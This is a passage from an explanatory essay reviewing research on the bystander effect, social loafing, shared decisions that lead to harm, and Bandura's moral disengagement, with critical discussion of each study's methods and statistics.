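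It is uncertain whether a larger group gives less help. Latané and Nida gave every comparison the same weight, regardless of how many people it involved. When Stalder looked at their totals weighted by sample size, groups helped at least as often as lone bystanders.

The result for separated bystanders also has a weakness, because all of those groups were hypothetical. Researchers had measured one person at a time and used the formula to calculate what a group would have done. However, Stalder found the same pattern in three later studies, two of which used real groups. These studies examined requests for help sent by e-mail or over the internet. As the number of recipients rose, each was less likely to respond, but the person asking was more likely to get an answer.

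Latané and Nida argued that when bystanders cannot see each other, only diffusion of responsibility holds them back. Stalder inferred that diffusion alone may be too weak to outweigh the advantage of having more potential helpers. People in separate rooms can also wait strategically, so the inference should cover strategic waiting as well as diffusion. If so, groups fail to help mainly when people can watch one another do nothing. This fits pluralistic ignorance well, but the two sets of studies also differed in other ways. Lone people helped 80% of the time in one set and 61% in the other, so the emergencies can't have been alike.

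### The average effect and the part played by danger

The largest quantitative summary is *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of 105 independent effects from studies between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, individuals helped less when other people were present (*g* = −0.35).

If 75% of people would help when alone, a standard conversion of the average bystander effect puts each person's rate at about 61% in company. If two such people act independently, the victim has an 85% chance of getting help. The average effect is therefore too small to make a pair less likely to help than one person, unless the two influence each other.

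Fischer and colleagues calculated the average with a fixed-effects model, which is usually understood to assume that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. That assumption is hard to believe when the studies range from dropped pencils to assaults, and their own analysis found a larger effect in some situations than in others. The figure of −0.35 is best read as an average over the studies that psychologists happened to run, not as a prediction for any particular emergency. A model that let the true effect vary would normally give a wider margin of error, and averaging does not remove publication bias.

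The bystander effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical cost. Fischer and colleagues explain this with the arousal-cost-reward model, in which people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated, and so help more. They also suggest that people can welcome other bystanders as physical support. In line with this, the effect was smaller when the bystanders were all men, when they were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants instead of passive confederates or only "virtually" present.

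The classic experiments that used confederates probably exaggerate how much ordinary company discourages people from helping, because a confederate told to sit still is more discouraging than most real bystanders. However, all of these comparisons are between studies, and studies of dangerous emergencies may differ from the others in many ways besides danger.

Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, varied the danger of a staged emergency in an experiment with 86 participants. Jarrett (2005), in *The bystander phenomenon revisited*, describes the procedure. Participants thought they were observing how men and women flirt, over a live video link to the next room, but they were watching prepared clips. In the third clip, an actor became aggressive towards a woman and finally violent. To vary the danger, the experimenters showed some participants a huge man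 in this role and others a skinny one. Half the participants watched alone. The rest sat with a confederate who, when the trouble began, shrugged and said he or she didn't want to get involved.

| Attacker | Went to help when alone | Went to help with the confederate present |
|---|---|---|
| Skinny man | 50% | 6% |
| Huge man | 44% | 40% |

Participants who heard the confederate's remark knew that the other person would not help, so they had nothing to gain by waiting. Strategic waiting therefore cannot easily explain the fall from 50% to 6%. The participants may have taken the shrug as a sign that the scene was not serious, or been embarrassed to make a fuss in front of somebody so unconcerned. Some may also have felt less responsible because another person was failing to act. A huge attacker makes it harder to believe that nothing is wrong, which would explain why the shrug had so little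 effect in that condition.

However, the experiment had only 86 people across four conditions, so the 6% probably represents one helper, and the four-point gap in the dangerous condition has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The results are reasonable evidence that danger weakens the effect, but they provide little evidence that it eliminates the effect entirely.

In *The Positive Bystander Effect*, Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013) report a field experiment involving theft, in which passive bystanders increased helping when the helper could expect serious negative consequences. The evidence is mixed for sexual violence, which usually involves some danger. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention* covers 17 studies that considered the presence of other bystanders. Other people inhibited intervention in some of these studies and encouraged it in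 others.

### Helping in public places

Laboratory groups are small, and experimenters can't ethically expose participants to a real attack. Researchers can avoid both limits in field studies, but they lose control over who is present.

Piliavin, Rodin and Piliavin (1969), in *Good Samaritanism*, staged collapses on New York subway trains during a run of several minutes between stops. On some trips the victim carried a cane, and on others he smelled of alcohol and held a bottle in a paper bag. Passengers helped the man with the cane without prompting on 62 of 65 trips, and the apparently drunk man on 19 of 38. Help did not come more slowly when more passengers were nearby. Everybody could see the man fall, so there was little doubt that something had happened, and passengers could not leave before the next station. But the victim never had just one witness, so we cannot tell from the study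 whether each passenger would have been more likely to help if alone.

*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, has since used surveillance footage to examine 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. Camera operators were told to record any public conflict, from an animated disagreement to serious violence. The researchers counted bystanders as intervening if they made calming gestures, blocked or pulled people apart, consoled a victim or gave practical help. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people regard central Cape Town as much less safe than the other two.

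Larger crowds were more likely to contain somebody who intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). At the average rate of intervention, the odds are about 10 to 1. One more bystander raises them to 11 to 1, and ten more raise them to about 26 to 1, or a 96% chance.

Philpot and colleagues say plainly that they did not test the bystander effect, so this finding does not refute it. The chance that someone in a crowd helps can rise even as each member's chance of helping falls. For example, if 5 bystanders each have a 40% chance of stepping in and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 92%. With 20 bystanders who each have only a 15% chance, it is 96%.

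The increase is small enough that individual bystanders may have been somewhat less likely to help in larger crowds. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom nearly 4, or roughly 23%, intervened. If every bystander had an independent 23% chance of intervening whatever the size of the crowd, each additional one would multiply the odds that someone helped by at least 1.3, not 1.10. Either a lower individual rate in larger crowds or clustering, where several people join in at some fights and nobody does at others, would produce the smaller figure. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

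The study also has more basic limits. It is correlational, so larger crowds may have gathered at conflicts that were easier to notice or to calm, although the researchers adjusted for how long each conflict lasted. The bystander effect concerns the difference between lone witnesses and groups, but few of these conflicts can have had a lone witness. The footage came from entertainment and business districts, where many bystanders may have been drinking. The researchers also counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including any friends who had come out with them, whose help reveals little about what strangers do.

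The individual effect did appear in a separate study of camera footage. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019), in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, coded the behaviour of 764 bystanders in 81 assaults known to the Copenhagen police. Each bystander was less likely to intervene as the number of others rose, although somebody intervened in 85% of the assaults. The researchers had predicted the opposite effect of numbers because the assaults were dangerous. Knowing one of the people in the fight mattered more than the number of bystanders.

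This result is more persuasive because it went against the prediction, but it has at least two possible explanations. People in a bigger crowd may hold back, or they may simply not be needed. Once two people have pulled the fighters apart, a third has nothing to do but still counts as a bystander who did not intervene. Latané and Nida recognised this problem in 1981, and for real groups they calculated individual rates from the group rate instead of counting helpers. The 85% also includes people who made matters worse. About three in ten of the interveners whom Liebst and colleagues coded pushed, threatened, hit or otherwise escalated the fight, though some of them also tried to calm it.

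The camera studies also complicate the claim about danger. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research on video footage, cites a study by Lindegaard and colleagues in which the likelihood of intervention was unrelated to the danger of the incident. This doesn't directly contradict the 2006 experiment, in which danger changed how much a companion's presence mattered, but lone participants were about as willing to face the huge man as the skinny one. In Copenhagen, however, each bystander was less likely to intervene in real assaults when the crowd was larger, so danger evidently does not always cancel the effect of group size.

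### How well the effect has been replicated

The field's best-known result comes from the 52 participants in the 1968 seizure experiment, and nobody appears to have published a modern direct replication. This may be because an ethics committee might object to convincing students that somebody nearby is choking, or because many psychology students would recognise the experiment from their textbooks.

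The general claim that individuals help less in company has much broader support, from the 48 of 56 comparisons in the 1981 review and the 105 effects in the 2011 meta-analysis. Most of that work dates from before psychologists routinely registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, but newer findings also often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018, of which 151 (55%) replicated. The bystander effect is better supported than a typical single finding, because many teams found it with different emergencies. But if those teams were more likely to publish when they found it, we can be less sure of its size than of its direction.

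Some studies that textbooks list as replications tested something else. Barleben and O'Mahony describe two studies by Mark Levine and colleagues as conceptual replications. In the first, from 2005, Manchester United supporters walking across a campus saw a jogger fall. They helped him more often if he wore a United shirt than if he wore a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. This study tested who gets help, not whether the number of bystanders matters. The second, by Levine and Crowther in 2008, varied the number of bystanders. Participants watched footage of a man attacking a woman and said whether they would intervene. Women said they were more likely to intervene among other women and less likely among men, while men said they were most willing when they were the only man among women. A further study of actual helping found the same pattern. If extra bystanders can raise or lower helping depending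 on who they are, the number of people present doesn't fully describe the situation.

*Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect* (Dolan, 2026) describes an online experiment by Oguni, Tham and Ishii that comes closest to a modern preregistered test. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. The 867 participants in Japan each had ten points, worth real money, and could give five to somebody who had none. They each decided three times, once as the only potential helper, once as one of three and once as one of five. One gift was enough, and any further gifts went to waste.

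In one experiment, giving fell steadily as the number of potential helpers rose. Participants had first written about a time they felt grateful, a calm time with somebody else, or their morning routine. Gratitude made people more generous overall, but giving fell by nearly the same amount in all three conditions. This is good evidence that people respond to the number of other potential helpers. But the experiment was a volunteer's dilemma, so even somebody who felt fully responsible had a reason to hold back. It also involved no emergency and no uncertainty about whether help was needed, and participants could not see what others were doing.

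Recent studies that describe an emergency in writing have produced weaker results. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024), 806 people in Spain considered a violent scene in which they were the only witness, and 752 considered one with other witnesses. The two groups did not differ significantly in their intentions to call the police, help the victim or confront the attacker. However, both groups said they were very likely to help, which left little room for a difference, and they did not have to act on their answers. The study also measured responsibility, which the earlier experiments had mostly not done. Participants rated the bystander's responsibility slightly higher when there was one witness (5.45 on average) than when there were several (5.14), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

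## Shared tasks and shared decisions

Bystanders have usually not agreed to do anything. They happen to be nearby when something goes wrong, and each has to work out whether she has a duty to act. Ruth and Tom, the two reviewers of database deletions, accepted that duty when they took the job. If people felt less responsible in groups only because they were unsure whose duty it was, assigning the duty would solve the problem.

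Sharing a role can create difficulties that a bystander does not face. A bystander who calls an ambulance knows that her call made a difference unless somebody else had already phoned. When people pool their work, nobody may be able to tell who did how much of it, and one person's choice in a joint decision may not change the outcome.

### Lost coordination and lost effort

*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) describes an experiment from the 1880s in which a researcher named Ringelmann asked workers to pull on a rope as hard as they could. People pulling alone averaged 63 kilograms. Three people together pulled 160 kilograms, and eight pulled 248, about half the total expected from eight separate pulls.

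This does not prove that anyone slacked, because people who pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions waste some of their strength even if they all try their hardest. To measure the slacking, a team led by Alan Ingham repeated the task in 1974 with blindfolded participants who wrongly believed that others were pulling too. Participants pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85% when they believed they had two or more. However, the other people stood and watched when they weren't supposed to be pulling, so a participant who believed he was pulling alone also had the largest audience and may have been showing off.

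Latané and colleagues switched to shouting and clapping, which are also tiring and easy to measure. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students at Ohio State University made as much noise as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or together. Each person in a pair produced 71% as much sound pressure as a person alone, and each person in a group of six produced 40%. But sound waves partly cancel each other out, and people don't reach their loudest at the same instant, so this experiment had the same problem as Ringelmann's.

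In the second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they could hear neither themselves nor anybody else. Before each trial, a voice on the headphones announced who was to shout. On some trials, the researchers switched one student's headphones to a different track. He heard that one or all of the others would shout with him, while the others heard that he would shout alone. Because he was actually shouting alone, any drop in his volume had to come from reduced effort rather than poor coordination with others. The size of the audience stayed the same throughout.

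| Group size | Output per person in a real group | Output when the person only believed he was in a group | Loss from reduced effort | Loss from poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 66% | 82% | 18 points | 16 points |
| Six | 36% | 74% | 26 points | 38 points |

The percentages are relative to shouting alone. Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort and poor coordination each accounted for about half of the loss, although poor coordination accounted for more in groups of six. Social loafing therefore occurs, but it is much smaller than the total loss in a group's output.

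The researchers did not ask how responsible the students felt for the noise, and they offered several explanations that do not require that feeling to change. One is that the students expected others to slack and saw no reason to make up for it. Another is that a student got his own score only when he shouted alone. Each student shouted 24 times, so it made sense to save his effort for those trials. If a group shares the credit equally, each of its *n* members receives only 1/*n* of the credit his effort earns. In a group of six, that would cut the reward for extra effort by five-sixths, yet the students cut their effort by only about a quarter. Most of their motivation to shout evidently did not depend on individual credit.

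In 1981, Williams, Harkins and Latané tested whether measuring students individually affected how hard they shouted. When students believed the equipment could always measure each person separately, they shouted about as hard in groups as alone. When they believed it never could, they held back even when alone. Their effort depended on accountability, that is, whether they believed somebody could trace the noise to them.

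The main summary of this research is a 1993 meta-analysis by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams of 78 studies, with tasks ranging from pumping air to evaluating poems. On average, people put in less effort when their work was pooled than when it was measured individually (*d* = 0.44), so a typical person doing pooled work tries less hard than about 67% of people working individually. The loafing largely disappeared when others could evaluate each group member's contribution. It was also weaker when people cared about the task, when they worked with friends or teammates instead of strangers, when their contribution was not redundant, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly. It was stronger among men than women, and in Western than in East Asian samples.

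This evidence is much broader than a single experiment could provide, but like most bystander research, it predates routine preregistration, so the average may be somewhat inflated. Karau and Williams explained the pattern with their collective effort model, in which people work hard to the extent that they expect their effort to produce a result they value. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an open textbook chapter, likewise attributes loafing to a belief that one's contribution is less noticeable or less necessary. These two beliefs are different, because someone can know that her work is visible and still think it makes no difference.

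### When one vote is enough to do harm

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what happens when one person's choice is less likely to decide the outcome. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, 10 euros each to agree to the killing of healthy young mice that had about two years left to live. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. They learned only afterwards that the mice in the experiment were surplus laboratory animals, all of which would have been gassed without it.

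Some participants decided alone whether one mouse would be killed, while others decided in groups of eight, without communicating, whether eight mice would be killed. Each group member who chose killing got 10 euros, whatever the others chose. If even one member chose it, all eight mice died.

Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, although eight mice's lives were now at stake. This difference was fairly small (*d* of about 0.28, by a standard conversion) and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The difference in the mice's survival was much larger. Just over half of the mice assigned to individuals survived, but none of those assigned to groups did.

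Falk and colleagues explain the choices with a simple model. Suppose a participant minds the death of the eight mice *c* times as much as she values 10 euros, and believes there is a probability *p* that all seven others will refuse. Taking the money gains her 1 and ensures that the mice die, so it is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing gains her nothing, and the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is the better choice when

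1 − *c* > −(1 − *p*)*c*

which simplifies to *c* < 1/*p*. A person deciding alone has a *p* of 1, so she takes the money only if she minds the deaths less than she values 10 euros. The median participant in a group put *p* at 10%. Somebody with that belief takes the money unless she minds the deaths more than ten times as much as she values 10 euros. Her concern for the mice has not changed, but refusing now buys only a one-in-ten chance of saving them.

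People's answers fitted the model. The less likely they thought it that their own choice would be decisive, the more often they chose to kill (a rank correlation of −0.54). But this correlation could also arise because people tend to expect others to choose as they do. Someone unwilling to kill a mouse may have been more likely to expect the other seven to refuse too. Participants also stated their beliefs just after choosing, when those who had chosen to kill could excuse their choice by saying they expected others to do the same.

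A second experiment, with 481 people, addresses most of these doubts. Participants could keep 10 euros or let 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, a single selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of 120 euros. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups (*d* of about 0.4). Falk and colleagues also paid 87 uninvolved people to predict accurately what the groups would do. Their estimates of the chance of being decisive were about the same as the participants' own, so participants do not seem to have been making excuses. After learning that their donation had been destroyed, groups unexpectedly got a second round, and selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Among people deciding alone, a second round made almost no difference.

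In the most informative version, the eight members chose one after another in random order, each knowing what the earlier ones had done. Of those who chose after somebody had destroyed the donation, 95% took their 10 euros, compared with only 32% of those who chose while it was still intact. Because the order was random, the two sets of people should have been equally generous on average. Their groups were also the same size, so the number of people sharing the decision cannot explain the gap.

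### The voter who can't change the outcome

These people may simply have been reasoning correctly. If a donation is already gone, refusing 10 euros helps no child, so someone who feels no less responsible could still take the money with a clear conscience. The sequential results support this explanation. People who could still save the donation were at least as generous as people deciding alone, though they had a larger donation to protect.

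Participants gave less weight to their powerlessness than the reply implies they should. With 58.6% of people choosing the killing, the chance that seven others all refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%. At those odds, refusing makes sense only if one minds the deaths about 500 times as much as one values 10 euros. Yet 41% refused. Some had overestimated their influence, but even among those who were certain they could not save the mice, 18% turned the money down. Falk and colleagues think these people were following a rule against killing whatever the consequences, though a few may have misunderstood.

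The reply is weaker as a claim about responsibility, because a person whose choice wasn't decisive still helped to bring about the outcome. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, if five members of a group chose the killing, four would have to change their minds before the outcome depended on the fifth, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, similarly said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him any more than it would excuse a murderer.

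Each member who reasons this way also takes the others' choices as given, although they are reasoning in the same way. Falk and colleagues estimate that participants minded the deaths of the eight mice as much as losing about 71 euros on average. That figure depends heavily on their model, but if it is roughly right, the groups killed mice whose lives most members valued far more than the money. A rule that lets each person correctly say her refusal would be useless can therefore serve everyone badly.

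Ruth and Tom work under the opposite rule, where either of them can stop a deletion, so Ruth can't say the records would have been lost anyway. Relying on Tom may give her a reason to check less carefully, but not to approve a deletion she knows to be harmful.

Unlike Falk and colleagues, El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) asked participants how responsible they felt, in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*. In London, 40 participants tried to win a bonus in trials that each involved a choice between two pictures of gambling devices. Sometimes the participant chose alone, and sometimes one other player also chose and one of the two choices counted. In other trials, five players decided by majority vote, or another player chose for the participant. On two-thirds of the trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome, either just before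 or just after they learned it.

Ratings fell at every step, and the differences were large and consistent across people. The table compares the ratings with the chance that a participant's choice would decide which gamble the group took. For the group of five, that chance is 37.5%, which is how often the other four would split two against two if they picked at random.

| Who chose | Chance that the participant's choice was decisive | Felt responsibility, rescaled |
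|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 100% | 100 |
| One of two players | 50% | 61 |
| Majority of five | 38% | 49 |
| Another player | 0% | 0 |

Because the rescaling fixes the top and bottom ratings at 100 and 0, only the middle two are informative, but they follow actual influence quite closely. If anything, people who shared the decision felt slightly more responsible than their influence warranted. This suggests that much of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility is an accurate judgement about who decided what. But the wording of the question may partly explain the match. El Zein and colleagues treated responsibility as a judgement about the causal link between a decision and its outcome, and participants might have given different ratings if asked whether they ought to answer for a loss.

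Participants did not use the group to escape blame either. Their responsibility ratings dropped after a loss when they had chosen alone, but not when they had chosen with others and their own choice had prevailed. El Zein and colleagues had expected them to disown losses more readily after deciding with others. Participants did claim extra credit when a group that had followed their choice won.

### Felt control with another player

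In El Zein's experiment, real influence and felt responsibility decreased together. To test whether another person's presence matters by itself, researchers need a situation in which the participant's own act still determines the outcome.

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues designed such a task for *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017) and repeated it in a brain scanner for *Losing Control in Social Situations* (2018). In the 2018 version, a balloon grew on a screen at an unpredictable speed towards a pin. If it burst, the participant lost 80 to 99 points, which were worth real money. She could stop it by pressing a button, but she then lost 1 to 30 points, fewer the longer she waited. On half of the 60 trials, a second avatar appeared beside hers, and she believed it belonged to another participant she had met that day. If the other player stopped the balloon first, the participant lost nothing,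 so, like a bystander, she had a reason to wait for someone else to act.

The other player was actually a computer program that seldom acted. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 to 8. The researchers analysed only trials in which the participant had stopped the balloon herself, and a red frame around her avatar confirmed that she had.

Participants rated their control lower when the other player was there, by an average of 0.46 points among the 20 people in the scanner and 0.26 among 19 others who played outside it. Dividing these drops by the spread of people's individual changes gives a *d* of roughly 0.5 and 0.4. These are moderate effects in small samples, and the second group's result would not have been statistically significant on its own. The drop was about the same whether participants had lost many points or few, so they were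 apparently not just shifting the blame for bad results. Worse results lowered the ratings whether or not the other player was there.

Beyer and colleagues suggest that having to think about what somebody else might do makes it harder to decide when to act, and that this difficulty makes people feel less in control. Their scans only partly support this. The precuneus, a region at the back of the brain that often becomes active when people think about others' minds, was more active when the other player was present. It was also more active on trials where participants felt less control, but that result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing four regions. They also tested whether precuneus activity accounted for the other player's effect on felt control, and found no evidence that it did.

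Another, simpler explanation is that participants have good reason to report slightly less control over the outcome when another player can also stop the balloon. A participant who presses the button cannot be sure that her press was needed, since the other player might have stepped in a moment later. She also could not have known at the start of the trial that the outcome would depend on her. The task keeps the link between pressing and losing points constant, but it can't keep constant what would have happened if she had not pressed.

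The brain's responses to outcomes changed as well. In the 2017 experiment, the team recorded the feedback-related negativity, a dip in electrical activity at the scalp roughly a quarter of a second after a person learns a result. The dip was smaller when another player was present, which Beyer and colleagues took to mean that people monitored the results of their actions less closely. The team predicted a weaker response in frontal areas in the 2018 scans, but found less activity only in visual and neighbouring areas. Using magnetic recordings, El Zein and colleagues found that the brain's response in the same time window weakened as participants' influence declined from full control to none. A smaller response to an outcome is not a measure of responsibility, but it could matter in practice if people who attend less to results also learn less from them, which neither team tested.

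The drop in reported control has been easy to reproduce. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, extended the work to a robot partner. Burke's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, provides a more independent check. In a series of online experiments, participants had to stop a growing circle or a ball rolling down a slope. They consistently reported less control when they had a partner, even when the outcome had moral consequences. But when Burke also measured temporal binding, people judged the gap between action and outcome as shorter when they had a partner, which researchers usually interpret as a stronger sense of agency. The finding that having a partner lowers felt control therefore rests on self-reports.

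### Named duties, visible work and weak partners

Giving a bystander a duty can greatly change her behaviour. In a study that Thomas Moriarty published in 1975, an actor left a radio on a beach blanket and a second actor stole it. When the first actor had asked a person nearby to watch his things, that person tried to stop the thief 95% of the time, compared with 20% when he had only asked for a light. The brief request was enough, without pay or the threat of punishment. But he asked only one person each time. The study didn't test what happens when two people on neighbouring blankets are asked, which is closer to Ruth and Tom's position. Naming them both as reviewers makes each one's duty clear, but each can still assume that the other is doing it well.

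Latane and colleagues looked to farming for evidence that individual duties raise effort. On Soviet collective farms, peasants moved from field to field with no stake in any of them, but each family could also work a small plot of its own. These plots took up less than 1% of the country's farmland and produced about a fifth of the value of its farm output. However, families could use or sell what they grew, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of responsibility from that of profit. They may also have chosen more valuable crops. Israeli kibbutzim, which also farmed collectively, got more milk from each cow than the country's other farms, so collective work evidently does not have to produce loafing.

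Making contributions visible is the best-supported way to reduce loafing, but it does not seem to restore felt control. In the balloon task, everybody could see who had acted, and participants still reported less control. *Social Agency as a continuum*, a review of how people experience acting with others, suggests that a weaker sense of agency may underlie both loafing and the bystander effect. The evidence that visibility reduces loafing without restoring felt control counts against a single cause, although no study seems to have measured effort and felt control in the same task.

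Visibility also works only for the part of the job that others can see. A sound meter records how loudly a student shouts, but an approval log records only that Ruth approved a request and when, not whether she read it. The log may therefore make her quicker to approve requests without making her more careful.

Loafing can reverse when people believe their partner is weak. In 1991, Williams and Karau had people list as many uses as they could for an everyday object, scored either individually or as a pair. Those who expected their partner to be lazy or incompetent produced more when their work was pooled than when it was scored individually, which the researchers called social compensation. This contradicts the idea that people always work less to avoid carrying a lazy partner. It is consistent with pivotality, because a weak partner makes one's own contribution more decisive. But people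 compensated only when they thought the task was important.

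## Bandura on harm done in groups and under authority

Falk and colleagues could explain why people in groups were more willing to let mice die by each person's expectation that refusing would achieve little. That explanation does not require any change in conscience. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) proposed such a change, arguing that people who act in groups or under orders can stop holding themselves to standards they still accept.

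### How people switch off self-restraint

In Bandura's theory, people learn moral standards as they grow up. An adult notices what she is doing, compares it with her standards, and approves of or condemns herself. Foreseeing that reaction restrains her before she acts. Ruth, the database reviewer, might refuse a harmful deletion because she knows she would despise herself for approving it, even if nobody else found out.

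This restraint works only when something activates it, and people have many ways of switching it off, a process Bandura called moral disengagement. It would explain how someone with one set of standards can be considerate at home and cruel at work.

Two of Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement are displacing responsibility onto an authority and diffusing it among everyone who takes part in the harm. The other six are presenting the harm as serving a good cause, giving it a harmless name, comparing it with something worse, playing down its effects, dehumanising the victims and blaming them.

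Suppose Ruth approves a deletion that she suspects is harmful. She is diffusing responsibility if she tells herself that Tom approved it as well, and displacing it if she tells herself that her manager ordered the team to clear the backlog. The remedies also differ, because removing Tom would stop her from sharing responsibility with him but not from displacing it onto her manager, and withdrawing the order would do the reverse.

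Bandura thought that division of labour, group decisions and collective action could all diffuse responsibility, but people's actual contributions differ a great deal between these arrangements. He quotes a prison guard who strapped men's legs to the chair in a gas chamber and said, "I never pulled the trigger." If nobody could have taken the guard's place, each execution depended on him, and his degree of responsibility was 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Someone who casts one of several surplus votes has a much lower degree. Bandura's term covers both cases, even though the guard misdescribes what he did and a voter who says she made little difference may be right.

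Bandura also overstated how much groups reduce felt responsibility when he wrote that "when everyone is responsible, no one really feels responsible." In El Zein and colleagues' gambling experiment, people who voted in a group of five rated their responsibility about halfway between deciding alone and having no say.

### The 1975 experiment

Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) tested diffusion of responsibility in an experiment where college students acted as supervisors who could punish a group of problem solvers with electric shocks for poor performance. *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, a doctoral thesis by Webber (2014), describes the cover story, which led the students to believe that the researchers were studying how effective punishment was in a decision-making task. The students had ten opportunities to choose how strong a shock to give, but nobody received one.

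Some students set the shocks personally, while others set them jointly with fellow supervisors. Before they began, they overheard the researchers talking over a microphone apparently left on by accident. Some heard the people they were about to punish described as perceptive and understanding, some heard them called "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about their character. Zimbardo (2004), in *A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil*, shortens the labels to "nice" and "animals" and adds that the students took part in groups of four.

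Students who shared the decision chose stronger shocks than those who decided personally. The group labelled "animalistic" received the strongest shocks and the humanised group the weakest, with the unlabelled group in between. According to Zimbardo, the three groups received about the same shock levels on the first occasion, and the differences grew over the remaining nine.

Students punished most harshly when they shared responsibility for punishing a dehumanised group. Webber writes that the dehumanising label raised punishment particularly when responsibility was diffuse, which would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. But the combined condition would also be the harshest if each factor added a fixed amount, so that result alone is not evidence of an interaction. The result for humanised groups is easier to interpret. Bandura reports that supervisors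 who were personally responsible for punishing these groups uniformly disavowed punishment.

The researchers also varied whether punishment improved performance. Students stayed lenient towards humanised groups even when shocks reliably worked. They punished dehumanised groups much more severely when the shocks usually failed. Zimbardo thinks the rise in shock levels shows that hurting people becomes increasingly pleasurable. Bandura thinks students took the lack of improvement as further proof that these people deserved punishment. His interpretation fits better, because students who enjoyed hurting people would have no reason to escalate most when punishment failed. Some students may instead have thought that a shock had failed because it was too weak.

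None of this shows that the students who shared a decision felt less responsible. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) acknowledges that researchers had "presumed rather than assessed" the psychological step between such conditions and punitive behaviour, because they had no measure of moral disengagement. The 1975 team did record what supervisors said about punishing people, and those who justified it gave stronger shocks than those who disapproved of it. But approving of a punishment is different from feeling that somebody else is responsible for it, and a person who has just given strong shocks has a motive to call them justified.

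Joint decisions can also make people look harsher than they are. If the shock is the average of three supervisors' settings, a supervisor who wants the recipients to get level 4 and expects the other two to choose level 3 has to choose level 6. She appears more punitive than a lone supervisor who chooses 4, although both want the same shock and may feel equally responsible for it. Researchers could check for this by asking each supervisor what level she wants the recipients to receive.

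Another possible explanation is accountability. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) asked 1,002 people how much to punish individuals who had caused a death, alone or with others. Participants assigned less punishment to each person who had acted with others, whether the death was intentional or accidental. The researchers attributed this to participants judging that each person had contributed less to the death. This leniency did not extend to failed attempts. A supervisor who shares a decision may therefore correctly expect less blame from other people, and act more harshly for that reason, while still judging herself as strictly as before.

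The "animalistic, rotten" label also combined two insults. Calling someone an animal denies his humanity, but calling him rotten says he has a bad character, which is a more ordinary reason for wanting to punish him. Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits*, separated the two in six large preregistered studies of attitudes to criminals. Support for harsh punishment depended on whether people attributed undesirable traits to the criminals, not on whether they denied them uniquely human ones. If the same was true in 1975, the students were punishing people they had learned to dislike, and the experiment is weaker evidence about dehumanisation than its labels suggest.

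A direct replication would be the best test of the effect of sharing the decision. If a result has not been directly replicated, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Nature, 2026) is a rough guide to how much confidence to have in it. In psychology, the equivalent of 28 of 58 papers replicated, or 49%. The typical effect in psychology also shrank, from a correlation of 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, this is a fall in Cohen's *d* from about 0.6 to 0.2.

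Even odds are therefore a reasonable starting point, but the sampled papers appeared between 2009 and 2018, at least 34 years after the shock experiment. The researchers found no significant trend within that decade and cautioned that older work might have done better or worse. In Falk and colleagues' much later experiments with mice and charity donations, people also chose harm more often in groups, which makes Bandura's behavioural result more believable, though not his explanation of it.

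### Anonymity and a scapegoat

In an earlier experiment, published around 1970, Zimbardo had groups of four young women give painful shocks to two others. Half the groups wore clothes that hid their appearance and had numbers instead of names. These women gave twice as much shock as the women who were identifiable. Zimbardo concluded that anything that makes people feel anonymous makes them more likely to do evil when the situation permits it.

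That conclusion is too broad. Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976), in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, point out that Zimbardo also tested women alone, and that anonymity then had the opposite effect on the shocks they gave. They add that he ran the two experiments separately, so nobody can use them to compare lone people with groups.

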